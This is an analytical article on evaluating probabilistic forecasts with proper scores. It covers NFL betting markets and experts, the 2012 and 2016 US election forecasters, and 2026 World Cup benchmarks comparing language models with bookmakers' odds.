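The 31,000 forecasts cover only about 500 games, so they are far from independent. The market's lead of four percentage points amounts to about 20 games. The earlier seasons showed a similar gap, which makes luck a less likely explanation.

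Experts do much better when someone averages their probabilities. In *Information Markets vs. Opinion Pools*, Chen, Chu and colleagues (2005) averaged the forecasts of 1,966 self-described experts for 210 NFL games in 2003 and found the result as accurate as two prediction markets. The forecasts came from a contest that used a proper score but gave prizes only to the top entrants, which Chen and colleagues point out rewards taking risks, so some entrants may have exaggerated their probabilities. With so few games, the study could easily have missed a small difference. But in the larger study, Probability Sports, from the same family of contests, was only 0.1 points behind the market.

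### Picking winners and beating the spread

The experts picked 62% of winners, so they clearly know something about football, but they did no better than chance against the spread, which requires different knowledge.

If the betting line makes a team a seven-point favourite, and actual margins scatter around the line with a standard deviation of 13.3 points, the favourite wins 70% of the time. Anyone who can tell which team is better will therefore be right 70% of the time. But the favourite wins by more than seven points only half the time. The handicap already accounts for the difference in strength, so picking the right side more than half the time requires information that the line lacks. The research blog Data Colada likewise notes that a forecaster can beat chance against the handicap only by predicting the games better than Las Vegas does.

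The results in *Measuring consensus in binary forecasts* (Song, Boulier and Stekler, 2009) fit this explanation. When forecasters agreed more, they picked winners more accurately, but they were no more accurate against the line. They probably agree more on mismatches, where the winner is easier to predict but the spread is also larger.

A bettor usually risks $11 to win $10, so he must be right 11/21 = 52.4% of the time to break even. To reach that rate, he would need to find lines that are wrong by about 0.8 points and know in which direction. If he could do this for every game, his RMSE for the margin would be 13.28 points instead of the market's 13.30, and his log score would be better by only 0.002 nats. Rounded to one decimal place, his RMSE would equal the market's.

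An expert's hit rate against the spread is hard to measure. Separating 52.4% from 50% by two standard errors takes about 1,700 games, or nearly seven NFL seasons of 256 games. Stekler and colleagues describe models that would have beaten the spread 59% of the time in 1983 and only 39% in 1984. So from a rate of 50% over two seasons, we can conclude that experts as a group had no large advantage over the line, but a few of them could have had a small one.

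### Four leagues from 2009 to 2025

These results are old, and sports betting has grown enormously since. *Predictability in Major League Sports* (2026) repeats the comparison for seventeen seasons of the NFL, NBA, MLB and National Hockey League (NHL). It compares probabilities from moneyline odds with those from a Bradley-Terry model, which gives each team a strength π and sets the chance that team i beats team j at πᵢ/(πᵢ + πⱼ). Strengths of 3 and 2, for example, give the stronger team a 60% chance. The model estimates strengths from earlier results in the same season and ignores venue. The study also includes a home rule, which gives every home team the same chance of winning, based on the season so far. It scores only games in the second half of each season.

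The last column shows how much of the moneyline's improvement over the home rule the Bradley-Terry model achieved.

| League | Measure | Home rule | Bradley-Terry | Moneyline | Share of improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLB | Hit rate | 53.7% | 56.6% | 58.6% | 58% |
| | Brier score | 0.249 | 0.245 | 0.239 | 40% |
| NBA | Hit rate | 57.1% | 65.2% | 69.4% | 66% |
| | Brier score | 0.245 | 0.218 | 0.199 | 59% |
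| NFL | Hit rate | 54.0% | 63.2% | 69.5% | 59% |
| | Brier score | 0.249 | 0.245 | 0.203 | 9% |
| NHL | Hit rate | 54.1% | 57.5% | 60.0% | 58% |
| | Brier score | 0.248 | 0.245 | 0.236 | 25% |

Hit rate and Brier score rank the three forecasts in the same order in every league. The model closes about 60% of the gap in every league by hit rate, but by Brier score it closes 59% in the NBA and only 9% in the NFL. Over 2,124 NFL games, the model's lead over the home rule is about six standard errors in hit rate, but less than one in Brier score if the two forecasts typically differ by 25 percentage points.

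The NFL model's probabilities must be poor, because giving every one of its favourites a 63.2% chance would have produced a Brier score of 0.632 × 0.368 = 0.233, better than the actual 0.245. The likely cause is overconfidence. An NFL team has played only about eight games by mid-season, and the best-fitting strength of an unbeaten team is infinite, which implies certain victory. If that team then lost, the model's Brier score for the game would be 1 and its log score penalty would be infinite. The study doesn't report log scores, so we can't see how often this happened.

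The Elo model of the forecasting website FiveThirtyEight uses mathematically the same formula for win probability, but it updates its ratings gradually and also accounts for margins, travel and rest. According to *Is the Football Power Index a Good Bet?*, the median game in 2022 moved a team's rating by 17 points, enough to change its chance against an equal opponent by about 2.5 percentage points, so a short winning streak can't make a team a certain winner. Xia's *Predictability in Major Sports Leagues* found that the betting market had a slightly better Brier score than this model for NFL games from 2009 to 2021, and also a better log loss and AUC.

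The newer data therefore confirm that markets forecast best, and that a simple model with sensibly estimated probabilities can come close. Coming close is still not enough to profit from betting. *Is the Football Power Index a Good Bet?* tests a rule of betting whenever a model's probability is higher than the one implied by the odds. The rule lost 3.7% of the money staked with the Elo model and 2.5% with a model from the broadcaster ESPN. The ESPN model's results ranged from a 17.7% profit in 2014 to a 24.5% loss in 2020, so one season of betting returns is weak evidence of a forecast's quality.

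Markets are also hard to rank by accuracy. *Prediction Markets vs. Sportsbooks* (Cotti, 2026) compared the prediction market Kalshi with the bookmaker DraftKings on 285 NFL games from the 2025–26 season. Kalshi had a slightly better Brier score, but most of its lead disappeared after Cotti adjusted for differences in the distribution of the two platforms' quoted probabilities. Both became less accurate as kick-off approached, the opposite of what researchers had found for NBA spreads, though a single season may be too short to establish a trend.

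## The 2012 US presidential election: one set of states, three rankings

A US presidential election gives a forecaster 51 contests on one day, compared with 256 games over several months in an NFL season. Each state and the District of Columbia holds one contest, and nearly all of them award all their electoral votes to the winner. In November 2012 Barack Obama beat Mitt Romney by 332 electoral votes to 206. Nate Silver, who wrote the FiveThirtyEight blog for *The New York Times*, had correctly predicted the winner of all 51 contests, and the press celebrated him as the best forecaster in the country.

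The writer Gwern Branwen and the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning, checked that verdict in *Was Nate Silver the Most Accurate 2012 Election Pundit?* (2012). They collected the final forecasts of Silver and his rivals and found that whether Silver was the most accurate depended on the measure.

| Forecaster | States called | Log score, summed over states | RMSE of state vote |
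|---|---|---|---|
| Drew Linzer | 50 of 50 | −0.93 | 2.53 |
| Sam Wang and Andrew Ferguson | 50 of 51 | −1.75 | 2.79 |
| Nate Silver | 51 of 51 | −2.06 | 1.86 |
| Simon Jackman | 51 of 51 | −2.25 | 2.25 |
| Jay DeSart and Thomas Holbrook | 50 of 51 | −3.30 | 2.41 |

These log scores are totals, so Silver's average is −0.040 nats per state. The table's RMSE figures come from the main text of the comparison, where Silver came first and Linzer sixth. A summary table at the end of the comparison gives Silver 1.82 instead of 1.86, which changes no ranks. The figure for Wang and Ferguson appears only in that summary table. The RMSE figures are errors in Obama's share of the vote, in percentage points, although the comparison labels them as errors in the margin. An error of one point in the share is about two points in the margin.

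### Florida

Wang and Ferguson, who ran the Princeton Election Consortium, missed only Florida, which they called for Romney and Obama won by less than a point. They had given each candidate a 50% chance there, so their log score for the state was ln 0.5, or −0.69 nats. Silver called Florida correctly, which gave him the higher hit rate, but the comparison rounded his 50.3% forecast for Obama to 50%, so his log score for the state was the same. Without the rounding, it would have been 0.006 nats higher.

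Gelman, Hullman and colleagues (2020), in *Information, incentives, and goals in election forecasts*, argue that naming the winner of a tied election deserves no more credit than calling a coin flip. BuzzFeed News' *Here's How We're Going To Grade The 2016 Election Forecasts* (2016) adopted a rule that gives half credit for tied odds. Under that rule, Wang and Ferguson would have scored 50.5 states out of 51.

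Their lead of 0.31 nats over Silver came from somewhat more confident forecasts in other states. North Carolina contributed the most, because they gave Romney an 84% chance there and Silver gave him 74%.

### Linzer's bolder probabilities

Linzer, a political scientist who published his forecasts on the site Votamatic, made even more confident forecasts. Six states account for slightly more than his whole lead of 1.13 nats over Silver.

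| State | Silver's probability for the winner | Linzer's | Linzer's gain in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Carolina | 74% | 91.5% | 0.21 |
| Virginia | 79% | 97.6% | 0.21 |
| Colorado | 80% | 98.3% | 0.21 |
| Florida | 50% | 60.4% | 0.19 |
| Iowa | 84% | 99.7% | 0.17 |
| New Hampshire | 85% | 99.8% | 0.16 |

Silver and Linzer expected nearly the same vote in Colorado but differed in how far they thought the polls could be wrong. If we assume normal distributions and the same expected lead, Silver's standard deviation was about two and a half times Linzer's.

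Colorado also gives a reason to doubt Linzer's confidence. He forecast that Obama would win 51.2% of the two-party vote and had a 98.3% chance of winning the state, which together imply a standard deviation of about 0.56 points. Obama got 52.7%, more than two and a half standard deviations above the forecast. An error that large should happen about once in a hundred forecasts. The log score for winners did not penalize it because Obama, the favourite, did better than forecast. An equally large error the other way would have given Romney the state and lowered Linzer's score by 4.1 nats. With that one change, Linzer's total would have been −5.0 and Silver's −3.4.

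Linzer checked his own forecasts in Votamatic's *Evaluating the Forecasting Model* (2012). By late October, his 90% intervals for the states' votes contained the result only about 70% of the time. He blames states with few polls and says he was not overconfident in the battlegrounds, which is hard to reconcile with his Colorado forecast. He also notes that Obama beat the polls in most battleground states. Bold forecasts for Obama were therefore bound to score well.

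A lead of 1.13 nats is not much evidence. It means that Linzer's forecast gave the actual results about three times the probability that Silver's did, if we treat the states as independent.

### Kentucky and West Virginia

Linzer ranks low on RMSE mostly because of errors in states where the winner was not in doubt. He forecast 45.1% for Obama in Kentucky and 42.8% in West Virginia, but Obama got 37.8% and 35.5%. Those two states account for about a third of Linzer's total squared error. They lower his log predictive probability by only about 0.001 nats, because he gave Obama almost no chance of winning either state.

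A reader of Wang (2012), *Feeding Karl Rove a bug*, used Branwen's data to recalculate the errors for ten swing states only. Linzer had the lowest RMSE at 0.64 points, followed by Silver at 0.65. Wang told readers that he had put very little effort into margins outside the swing states because they had little practical consequence. This is a sensible way to forecast an election, but it tends to produce a poor RMSE over all the states.

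The RMSE ranking also has technical problems, because the forecasters predicted different quantities and covered different states. Linzer forecast shares of the two-party vote, while Silver forecast shares of all votes, which are nearly a percentage point lower for Obama. Linzer calculated his RMSE as 2.3. Scoring his forecasts against shares of all votes would raise that to about 2.5, so the mismatch probably explains most of the difference from Branwen's figure. Josh Putnam, second on RMSE at 2.03, published shares for only 32 states, excluding Kentucky and West Virginia.

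A forecast can also predict vote shares fairly accurately but assign very poor probabilities. The blog Margin of Error, whose simple model relied mainly on the economy and approval ratings, had an RMSE of 2.43, slightly better than Linzer's, but a log score of −10.21.

Branwen also calculated an RMSE that pooled the state errors with errors in the national popular vote and the electoral vote, and admitted that this was not quite orthodox. Silver fell to fourth on this measure. He had forecast 313 electoral votes, the mean of his simulations, although his single most likely result was 332, the actual total. This 19-vote error makes up two-thirds of his squared error on the pooled measure, which counts a missed electoral vote the same as a missed percentage point.

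### Was a perfect record too good?

A calibrated forecaster misses some calls, so Silver's 51 correct calls out of 51, after only one missed state in 2008, might mean that he was too cautious. The number of misses he should have expected in 2012 is the sum of the chances he gave to the underdogs: 50% in Florida, 26% in North Carolina, 21% in Virginia, 20% in Colorado, and so on down to 1% in Michigan. The total is 1.7.

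If the states were independent, the chance of no misses would be the product of the probabilities he gave his favourites. They all won, so this product is e^(−2.06), or 13%, where −2.06 is his log score. A result with a one-in-eight chance is weak evidence of underconfidence. Adding up the chances of a miss in each state gives 1.5 expected misses for Wang and Ferguson, who had one, and 0.8 for Linzer, who had none.

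Silver's forecasts for the 33 Senate races that year imply another 1.6 expected misses, and he had two. The difference between the 3.3 misses expected over both sets of contests and the two he had is unremarkable.

### The Senate races

Silver missed two Senate races, North Dakota and Montana. In North Dakota he gave the Republican, Rick Berg, a 92% chance, and Berg lost. That race added 2.53 nats to Silver's log loss, more than all 51 presidential contests combined. In Montana he gave the winning Democrat a 34% chance, which added another 1.08 nats. Wang favored the Democrats in both states, at 75% and 69%, and his log loss for the two races combined was 0.66 nats.

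| Forecaster | Senate log score, summed | Senate Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and Ferguson | −2.90 | 0.012 |
| Silver | −4.91 | 0.045 |
| Intrade (prediction market) | −5.81 | 0.049 |

Wang published probabilities for only the ten closest races. When Branwen asked about the others, Wang said he regarded them as 95% bets, and those nominal probabilities account for about 1.2 of his 2.9 nats. On the ten close races alone, his lead over Silver grows from 2.0 nats to 2.9. Wang also reports Brier scores for those ten, 0.039 for himself and 0.221 for Silver, but the probabilities he lists give 0.035 and 0.147, which still put him well ahead.

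Counts of correct calls are harder to interpret. *EVP's Track Record in 2012* compares Wang's 10 correct calls out of 10 with Silver's 31 out of 33, although most of Silver's extra races were easy to call.

Wang suspects that Silver's model went wrong by mixing in "fundamentals", meaning information other than polls. Two races can't establish that.

### Forecasts of 0% and 100%

As a benchmark, Branwen included a forecast that repeated the 2008 map with complete certainty. It got 49 of 51 states right, and its Brier score of 0.039 was better than Margin of Error's 0.051. Its log score was minus infinity because it gave Obama a 100% chance of winning Indiana and North Carolina, and he lost both.

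Wang and Ferguson took the same risk with the presidency by giving Obama a 100% chance of winning. They received a perfect log score of zero, while Silver received −0.10 nats for his 90.9%. If Obama had lost, a 100% forecast would also have scored minus infinity. Branwen assumes Wang and Ferguson meant a probability too close to 100% to be worth writing out.

Rounding causes the same trouble on a larger scale. Silver's published probabilities, for example, include 0% for Obama in Alabama and many other states, and his rivals' lists have zeros too. If Obama had won Alabama, they would all have scored minus infinity, so the log score could not have ranked them. When BuzzFeed News graded the 2016 forecasts, it counted every 0% as 0.01%, which limits the penalty for a surprise to 9.2 nats. This limit is arbitrary, since counting zeros as 0.1% would have made it 6.9 nats.

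The log score punishes false certainty harshly, and some people see this as the reason to use it. The blogger Benjamin Chabot-Hanowell made this case in November 2012. Suppose Obama's true chance of winning Texas is 1 in 1,000, and one model puts it at zero and another at 1 in 400. If Obama loses, both the Brier score and the log score rank the zero forecast higher, the log score by 0.0025 nats. Chabot-Hanowell finds this result perverse in the Brier score. The two scores rank the models differently only over enough elections for the rare event to happen, which would take thousands of years for a single state.

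### Why 51 states are not 51 trials

All these totals count each state as a separate test, but polling errors tend to recur from state to state. In *Comparing election outcomes to our forecast and to the previous election*, Gelman and Morris (2020) looked at how many states fell inside their 95% intervals in the 2020 election. They attributed the good result to luck, since many states would have fallen outside at once if Joe Biden had done slightly worse.

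In 2012, one of Wang's readers objected that correlated states can't show whether an 80% forecast is right 80% of the time. Wang replied that correlation leaves the expected number of misses unchanged. That is true, but correlation greatly widens the spread around that number. Suppose a single national swing decides everything, so that Obama wins states strictly in the order of Silver's probabilities. Silver's expected number of misses is still 1.7, but his chance of no misses rises from 13% to 24%, and his chance of five or more rises from about 1% to 15%.

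Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024), in *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, give a formula for the simplest case. If a forecaster calls N states in each of T elections, and ρ is the correlation between being right in one state and being right in another in the same year, the variance of the measured hit rate is

σ²(1 − ρ)/(N × T) + σ²ρ/T

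where σ² is the variance for a single state. More states shrink only the first term. In one election, N correlated states are worth N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones, so with an invented ρ of 0.2, 51 states are worth fewer than five.

Grimmer and colleagues calculate that, judged only on who wins the presidency, a forecaster who is right 89% of the time would need 2,588 years of elections to be 95% sure of having a better record than one who is right 85% of the time. Andrew Gelman, in *Why are we making probabilistic election forecasts?* (2024), objects that this treats each election as a binary outcome, when forecasters also predict the margin. Vote margins carry more information, but a national polling error shifts them in every state, so using margins doesn't remove the correlation between states.

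### Scoring the whole map

The correct log score for correlated states is the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the full list of actual state winners. *Ranking the election forecasters* (2016) credits this proposal to the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg. An analyst can also compute the score one state at a time, as long as each probability is conditional on the results in the states already scored.

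Suppose a forecaster gives a candidate an 80% chance of winning each of two states and a 75% chance of winning both. The candidate then has a 15% chance of losing both, a 5% chance of winning only the first, and a 5% chance of winning only the second.

| Result | States scored separately | Scored jointly |
|---|---|---|
| Wins both | −0.45 | −0.29 |
| Splits them | −1.83 | −3.00 |
| Loses both | −3.22 | −1.90 |

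A forecaster who predicts that the states will move together gets a better joint score if they do. Scoring the states separately penalizes her twice for one polling error.

We can't compute joint scores for 2012 from the state probabilities alone, but the single-swing assumption gives an extreme case. Under that assumption, the actual map required a swing large enough for Obama to win Florida but too small for him to win North Carolina. Silver's probability for that is 50% − 26% = 24%, Wang and Ferguson's is 34%, and Linzer's is about 47%. The forecasts rank in the same order as before, but Linzer's lead over Silver shrinks from 1.13 nats to 0.66.

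For 2020, real joint scores exist. *Scoring 2020 U.S. Presidential Election Predictions* (2020) scored each state separately and added up the results, and a reader then calculated the joint scores. In nats, the model of *The Economist* led FiveThirtyEight on both measures, with −5.21 against −6.40 on the separate scores and −5.43 against −6.26 on the joint ones. *The Economist* had given the actual map a probability of about 0.44%, and FiveThirtyEight about 0.19%. The ratio between these probabilities, 2.3, is no more decisive than Linzer's lead in 2012. Joint scores estimated from simulations are also noisy, because a map with a 0.19% chance turns up only about 19 times in 10,000 simulated elections.

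Gelman and colleagues, two of whom worked on the *Economist* model, thought that FiveThirtyEight's correlations between states were too low that year. At one point its forecast implied that Trump would still have a 30% chance of losing the election if he won California. A forecaster who sets the correlations too low has to make each state too uncertain in order to get a reasonable national spread, and that lowers the score for each state when the favourites win.

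### The same forecasters in 2016

In 2016 some favourites lost. BuzzFeed News' *Grading The 2016 Election Forecasts* (2016) found that Wang called the most states correctly, 46 plus the District of Columbia, against 45 for FiveThirtyEight and almost everyone else. But he had also given Hillary Clinton a 99% chance of winning the presidency, for a log loss of 4.6 nats when Donald Trump won. FiveThirtyEight had given Trump 29%, for a log loss of 1.2 nats, and had the best state-level Brier and log scores. A 50% forecast would still have scored better than FiveThirtyEight's on the presidency, and Good Authority's *Which election forecast was the most accurate?* (2016) found the same for every forecast it graded.

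Wang and Silver forecast very similar margins. In the Princeton Election Consortium's *Two ways to estimate primary outcomes without polls (transcript)*, Wang explains that he allowed for a shared polling error of less than one percentage point, while FiveThirtyEight allowed for about four. If Clinton had led by 2.2 points in both forecasts, a standard deviation of 0.9 points would have given her a 99% chance of winning, and one of 4 points a 71% chance.

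The Huffington Post and FiveThirtyEight missed the same five states. The Huffington Post had given Trump about a 1% chance in each of Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, which lowered its log probability by 13.8 nats. FiveThirtyEight had given him 17% to 23% in those states, which lowered its log probability by 4.8 nats. The expected number of misses was 1.3 under the Huffington Post's probabilities and 5.4 under FiveThirtyEight's. Novak (2016), in *Be Wrong the Right Number of Times*, also finds that five was the most likely number of misses for FiveThirtyEight. He warns against reading too much into such counts, because a shared polling error can produce many misses at once even when each state's probability was reasonable.

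For the Senate races, two proper scores again favored different forecasts. One of FiveThirtyEight's models had the best Brier score, but it had been too confident that Russ Feingold would win in Wisconsin, and *The New York Times* had the best log score.

Linzer, who had the best log score of 2012, made the 2016 forecast for the website Daily Kos. He says in Votamatic's *The forecasts were wrong. Trump won. What happened?* (2016) that it gave Trump around a 12% chance. Its state probabilities were among the worst that BuzzFeed News graded, and the log score penalized it especially heavily for its near-certainty about Michigan. But it predicted the two-party vote in each state more accurately than FiveThirtyEight, partly because FiveThirtyEight had underestimated Trump by more than Linzer had in safe Republican states such as West Virginia. Linzer therefore did worse than Silver on the log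 score and better on RMSE in 2016, the reverse of their 2012 results.

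## Football in 2026: language models against bookmakers

The men's football World Cup of June and July 2026 had 104 matches over five weeks, each with three possible results. Five research groups used it to test how well language models, the AI systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, make forecasts. A future tournament is a good test because no model can have seen the results in its training data.

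Forecasts of a win, draw or loss usually refer to the score after 90 minutes and stoppage time, so a knockout match that goes to extra time counts as a draw. The hit rate below is the share of matches in which the forecast gave the highest probability to the outcome that occurred, whether a win, draw or loss.

### Same picks, different log losses

In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, Ding, Guo and Xu (2026) asked four language models to forecast each match about a day before kickoff. Each model searched the web, gave a probability for each outcome and chose a virtual bet of up to $100. The betting market was the fifth competitor, with probabilities implied by published odds. The Brier scores here sum the squared errors for the three outcomes without halving the total, so they range from 0 to 2.

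| Forecaster | Hit rate | Brier score | Log loss | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 68.3% | 0.4706 | 0.803 | 0.097 |
| Claude | 66.4% | 0.4705 | 0.806 | 0.116 |
| Betting market | 68.3% | 0.4688 | 0.807 | – |
| ChatGPT | 68.3% | 0.4729 | 0.814 | 0.111 |
| Gemini | 65.4% | 0.4828 | 0.820 | 0.068 |

ChatGPT and Grok picked the same outcome in all 104 matches, so both were right 71 times. Grok's log loss was still lower by 0.011 nats a match, which means it gave the tournament's full set of results about three times the probability that ChatGPT did.

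The calibration errors of ChatGPT and Grok suggest why Grok had the lower log loss. To compute the expected calibration error, an analyst sorts the picks into ten bins by stated probability and finds the gap in each bin between the average stated probability and the share of picks that were correct. The error is the average gap, with each bin weighted by its number of matches. Ding and colleagues found that all four models were underconfident throughout. When every bin errs in that direction, the calibration error equals the hit rate minus the average stated probability. ChatGPT must therefore have given its picks an average probability of 57.2% (68.3 − 11.1), and Grok 58.6%. Since the picks were correct 68.3% of the time, Grok's higher probabilities improved its log loss. By a rough calculation, this accounts for about half the gap between the two models. If the same picks had been correct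 only 55% of the time, Grok's extra confidence would have made its log loss slightly worse.

Claude picked two fewer winners than ChatGPT but had the lower log loss. The two models disagreed on only two matches, and ChatGPT was right both times. Both matches were close to even, so the misses added very little to Claude's log loss, and Claude more than made up for them in the other matches. It must have put more probability than ChatGPT on the favourites that won, or on the draws and upsets that happened when they didn't. Its picks averaged only 54.8%, so boldness can't explain its lower log loss.

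The market had the best Brier score, but Grok and Claude had lower log losses. A few upsets could explain this, because log loss gives them more weight than the Brier score does. Raising an outcome's probability from 10% to 12% gains 0.18 nats if it happens, more than five times the gain from raising a winning favourite from 60% to 62%. The reduction in the outcome's squared error, which the Brier score uses, is only a little over twice as large as the favourite's. Grok's total lead over the market is about 0.4 nats, so two or three upsets at 12% instead of 10% would be enough to produce it.

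The market's lead on the Brier score is also fragile. In Ding and colleagues' own figures, Gemini had the best score in the group stage (0.485 against the market's 0.486) and Grok had the best in the knockout rounds (0.425 against 0.431), although they write that the market led in both phases of the tournament.

### Why Gemini looked well calibrated

Gemini had the lowest calibration error but the worst Brier score. By the same subtraction, the probabilities it gave its picks averaged 58.6%, the same as Grok's. Favourites won more often in this tournament than the odds implied, and Gemini was underconfident. Its calibration error was lower only because it picked three fewer winners, which brought its hit rate down closer to its stated probabilities.

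Expected calibration error in this form also does not measure how a forecaster splits the remaining probability between the other two outcomes, or how well it separates likely winners from doubtful ones. It is noisy too. If 104 picks fell evenly into five bins, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have an error of about 0.08 by chance alone, more than Gemini's 0.068.

Gemini's poor Brier score came entirely from the knockout rounds. It picked 23 of 32 winners there, as many as the other models, but its Brier score was 0.477 and theirs were between 0.425 and 0.429. A gap over only 32 matches is weak evidence of a lasting fault.

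### Betting returns

The virtual bets rank the models differently again.

| Model | Log loss | Bets | Staked | Profit | Return | Bets against the market's favourite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 0.803 | 104 | $6,305 | +$650 | +10.3% | 5% |
| Claude | 0.806 | 73 | $1,519 | −$275 | −18.1% | 58% |
| ChatGPT | 0.814 | 55 | $1,471 | +$118 | +8.0% | 36% |
| Gemini | 0.820 | 103 | $8,660 | +$322 | +3.7% | 14% |

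Claude had the second-best log loss but was the only model to lose money, while Gemini had the worst log loss and made a profit. The log losses imply quite different results for a bettor who uses Kelly's rule at the market's odds without the margin. He would have gained about half his starting wealth with Grok's probabilities, roughly broken even with Claude's, and lost about half with ChatGPT's and about three-quarters with Gemini's.

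The actual returns differ because the models didn't bet this way. Claude mostly backed draws and outsiders to which it gave a higher probability than the odds implied, and it tended to stake more when it was less confident. Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini lost money on bets against the market's favourite. Grok made 33% on such bets, but it placed only five.

A bettor who knew nothing about football would have made $1,041, a return of 10.0%, by betting $100 on the market's favourite in every match. The standard error of that return is about seven percentage points, so even this profit could easily be luck. Claude's loss is also less than one and a half standard errors from zero.

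*Not feeling the buzz* (2023) gives further reasons to distrust betting returns as a measure of forecasts. Average odds are already a good forecast, so a bettor can profit just by finding a bookmaker whose odds are well above the average. A few unusual odds or data errors can also change the returns. The paper cites Wunderlich and Memmert (2020), who showed that returns are not a valid measure of a model's accuracy.

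A poor forecaster can even have a positive expected return. *Beating the market with a bad predictive model* (2020) applies this idea to sports betting. As an invented example, suppose a bookmaker offers even money on both teams in every game, with no margin. In half the games, the home team's true chance is 60%, and the bettor's model gives 60%. In the other half, the true chance is 50%, and his model gives 20%. With equal stakes, he expects to make 20% on the first group and break even on the second, for an overall return of 10%. His log score is worse than the bookmaker's by 0.10 nats a game, and he would soon be ruined if he used his model's probabilities to set his stakes by Kelly's rule.

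Betting returns are noisy even over many thousands of bets. Clegg, Song and Cartlidge (2026), in *A market-initialised accelerated failure time model for in-play football forecasting*, tested a model that updates its forecast every minute during a match. The model was less accurate than the prices on the Betfair exchange, yet it returned 1.0% over 37,467 simulated bets. The 95% interval is wide, from −3.8% to 5.9%, partly because the bets came from just 280 matches. Clegg and colleagues call the profit preliminary and warn that a real bettor might not have got those prices.

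### Seven models under the same conditions

In Ding and colleagues' study, each model chose what to search for, so differences in skill are hard to separate from differences in information. *LLM-SoccerArena* (Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on all 104 matches, with and without web search, at three times before kick-off. It used two versions of the prompt, one asking for the most likely score first and the other for probabilities first. Every combination was included, which gives 104 × 7 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 8,736 forecasts.

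The first column of figures below gives the Brier score for forecasts made a day before kick-off, averaged over both search conditions and both prompts. The other columns come from forecasts made two hours before kick-off, with search allowed and probabilities first, which are the closest match to the bookmakers' closing odds. RPS is the ranked probability score. Lower is better for both measures.

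| Forecaster | Brier, a day before | Brier | Log loss | RPS | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.506 | 0.497 | 0.842 | 0.150 | 63.5% |
| Closing odds | – | 0.498 | 0.844 | 0.150 | 63.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.517 | 0.500 | 0.846 | 0.152 | 64.4% |
| Average of the seven models | – | 0.507 | 0.857 | 0.154 | 64.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.520 | 0.506 | 0.859 | 0.153 | 63.5% |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.524 | 0.511 | 0.865 | 0.153 | 62.5% |
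| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.528 | 0.517 | 0.871 | 0.158 | 61.5% |
| Mistral Large | 0.546 | 0.518 | 0.875 | 0.159 | 65.9% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 0.527 | 0.529 | 0.888 | 0.163 | 60.1% |

Gemini and the closing odds were practically tied, with a difference in Brier score of 0.001 (95% interval −0.006 to 0.008). This isn't strong evidence that Gemini can forecast football as well as bookmakers, because a model with web search can look up the odds. Search made the models' written explanations far more likely to mention the odds.

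Mistral had the highest hit rate and the second-worst log loss. Its lead over Gemini in hit rate is about two and a half matches (tied picks earn partial credit). Mistral's scores also have the narrowest uncertainty range, as we would expect if its probabilities stayed close to equal, because its score would then never change much on any one match. If so, Mistral identified the favourites correctly but gave them too little probability.

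None of the differences between models was statistically significant. For each of the 21 pairs, Schröder and colleagues calculated the difference in Brier score in each match. If two models are equally good, each difference is as likely to favour one as the other, so the researchers flipped the signs at random 10,000 times and counted how often chance produced a gap at least as large as the real one. They then applied the Holm correction, which multiplies the smallest of the 21 p-values by 21, the next by 20, and so on. GPT-5.5 and Mistral came closest to a significant difference, with a corrected p-value of 0.055. Their uncorrected p-value of about 0.003 would look convincing in a single comparison, but one p-value that small is less surprising among 21.

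The models made similar forecasts, so there was little difference between them for a test to detect. Their probabilities had an average correlation of 0.94, and averaging all seven models' forecasts improved the Brier score by only 0.005 over the typical model. Web search helped more, improving the average score from 0.535 to 0.512, and this improvement remained significant after correction. The order of the prompt had no clear effect on accuracy, and waiting until two hours before kick-off barely improved it.

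Scores from different World Cup studies are not comparable, even for the same matches. In Ding and colleagues' study, the market odds predicted 71 outcomes correctly and had a Brier score of 0.469, while the closing odds in LLM-SoccerArena predicted 66 correctly and had a score of 0.498. Ding and colleagues mostly used opening odds from a single bookmaker, which should, if anything, be less accurate than closing odds. The choice of odds is unlikely to explain so large a gap, so the studies may have recorded some results differently. The models' rankings also differed, with Gemini last in one study and first in the other.

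### Favourites and missing draws

*WORLDCUP ARENA* (Wang, Bian and colleagues, 2026) had six language models with web search make seven predictions for every match. On average, the models picked the right outcome 63.9% of the time. That hit rate is easy to reach, since always backing the bookmaker's favourite gave 64.4%, or 67 correct picks. Only Claude did better, by two matches. Each model picked the favourite in between 86% and 90% of matches, so its hit rate is a poor measure of what it could add to the odds.

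The models predicted between 8 and 14 draws, while Wang and colleagues count 27 actual draws (Schröder and colleagues' draw rate implies 29). Wang and colleagues describe the models as too conservative about draws, but a forecaster who wants the highest hit rate should almost never pick a draw, because it is rarely the most likely of the three outcomes. If the chances are 40% for a home win, 28% for a draw and 32% for an away win, picking the draw instead of the home win lowers the chance of being right from 40% to 28%. Over a hundred such matches, an ideal forecaster would pick no draws, even though about 28 would occur.

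Probabilities are a better test of whether the models underrate draws. In LLM-SoccerArena, the models gave draws an average probability of 24.7%, and 27.9% of matches were drawn, a difference well within chance. In Ding and colleagues' study, the models gave draws about 23%, and so did the market. Neither study shows a clear bias against draws.

The way points are counted can also change which model wins. Wang and colleagues got three different winners when they added up their models' points in five ways, including over the whole tournament, over its second half only, and with every day counting equally. In *AI World Cup 2026* (Shianifar and Faiud, 2026), ten models predicted the whole tournament before it began. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got the most group-stage outcomes right, 46 of 72, but finished sixth on points. GPT-5.5 Thinking got 42 right and finished first, mainly because it predicted the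 knockout stage better and the points system gave that stage a lot of weight.

### One distribution, two hit rates

The same forecast can have very different hit rates depending on how we turn it into a pick. Liang (2026), in *From Score Matrices to Football-Aware Match-State Simulation*, tested a statistical model on the first 150 matches of the 2025–26 English Premier League season. The model gives a probability to every exact score. Adding up these probabilities for each outcome (home win, draw or away win) and picking the most probable one gave the right outcome in 80 matches, or 53.3%. Picking the outcome of the most likely exact score gave the right one in only 48, or 32.0%.

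The reason is that a draw has few plausible scores and a win has many. Models like Liang's start from the Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts of rare events. If a team scores λ goals on average, its chance of scoring exactly k is

e^(−λ) λᵏ / k!

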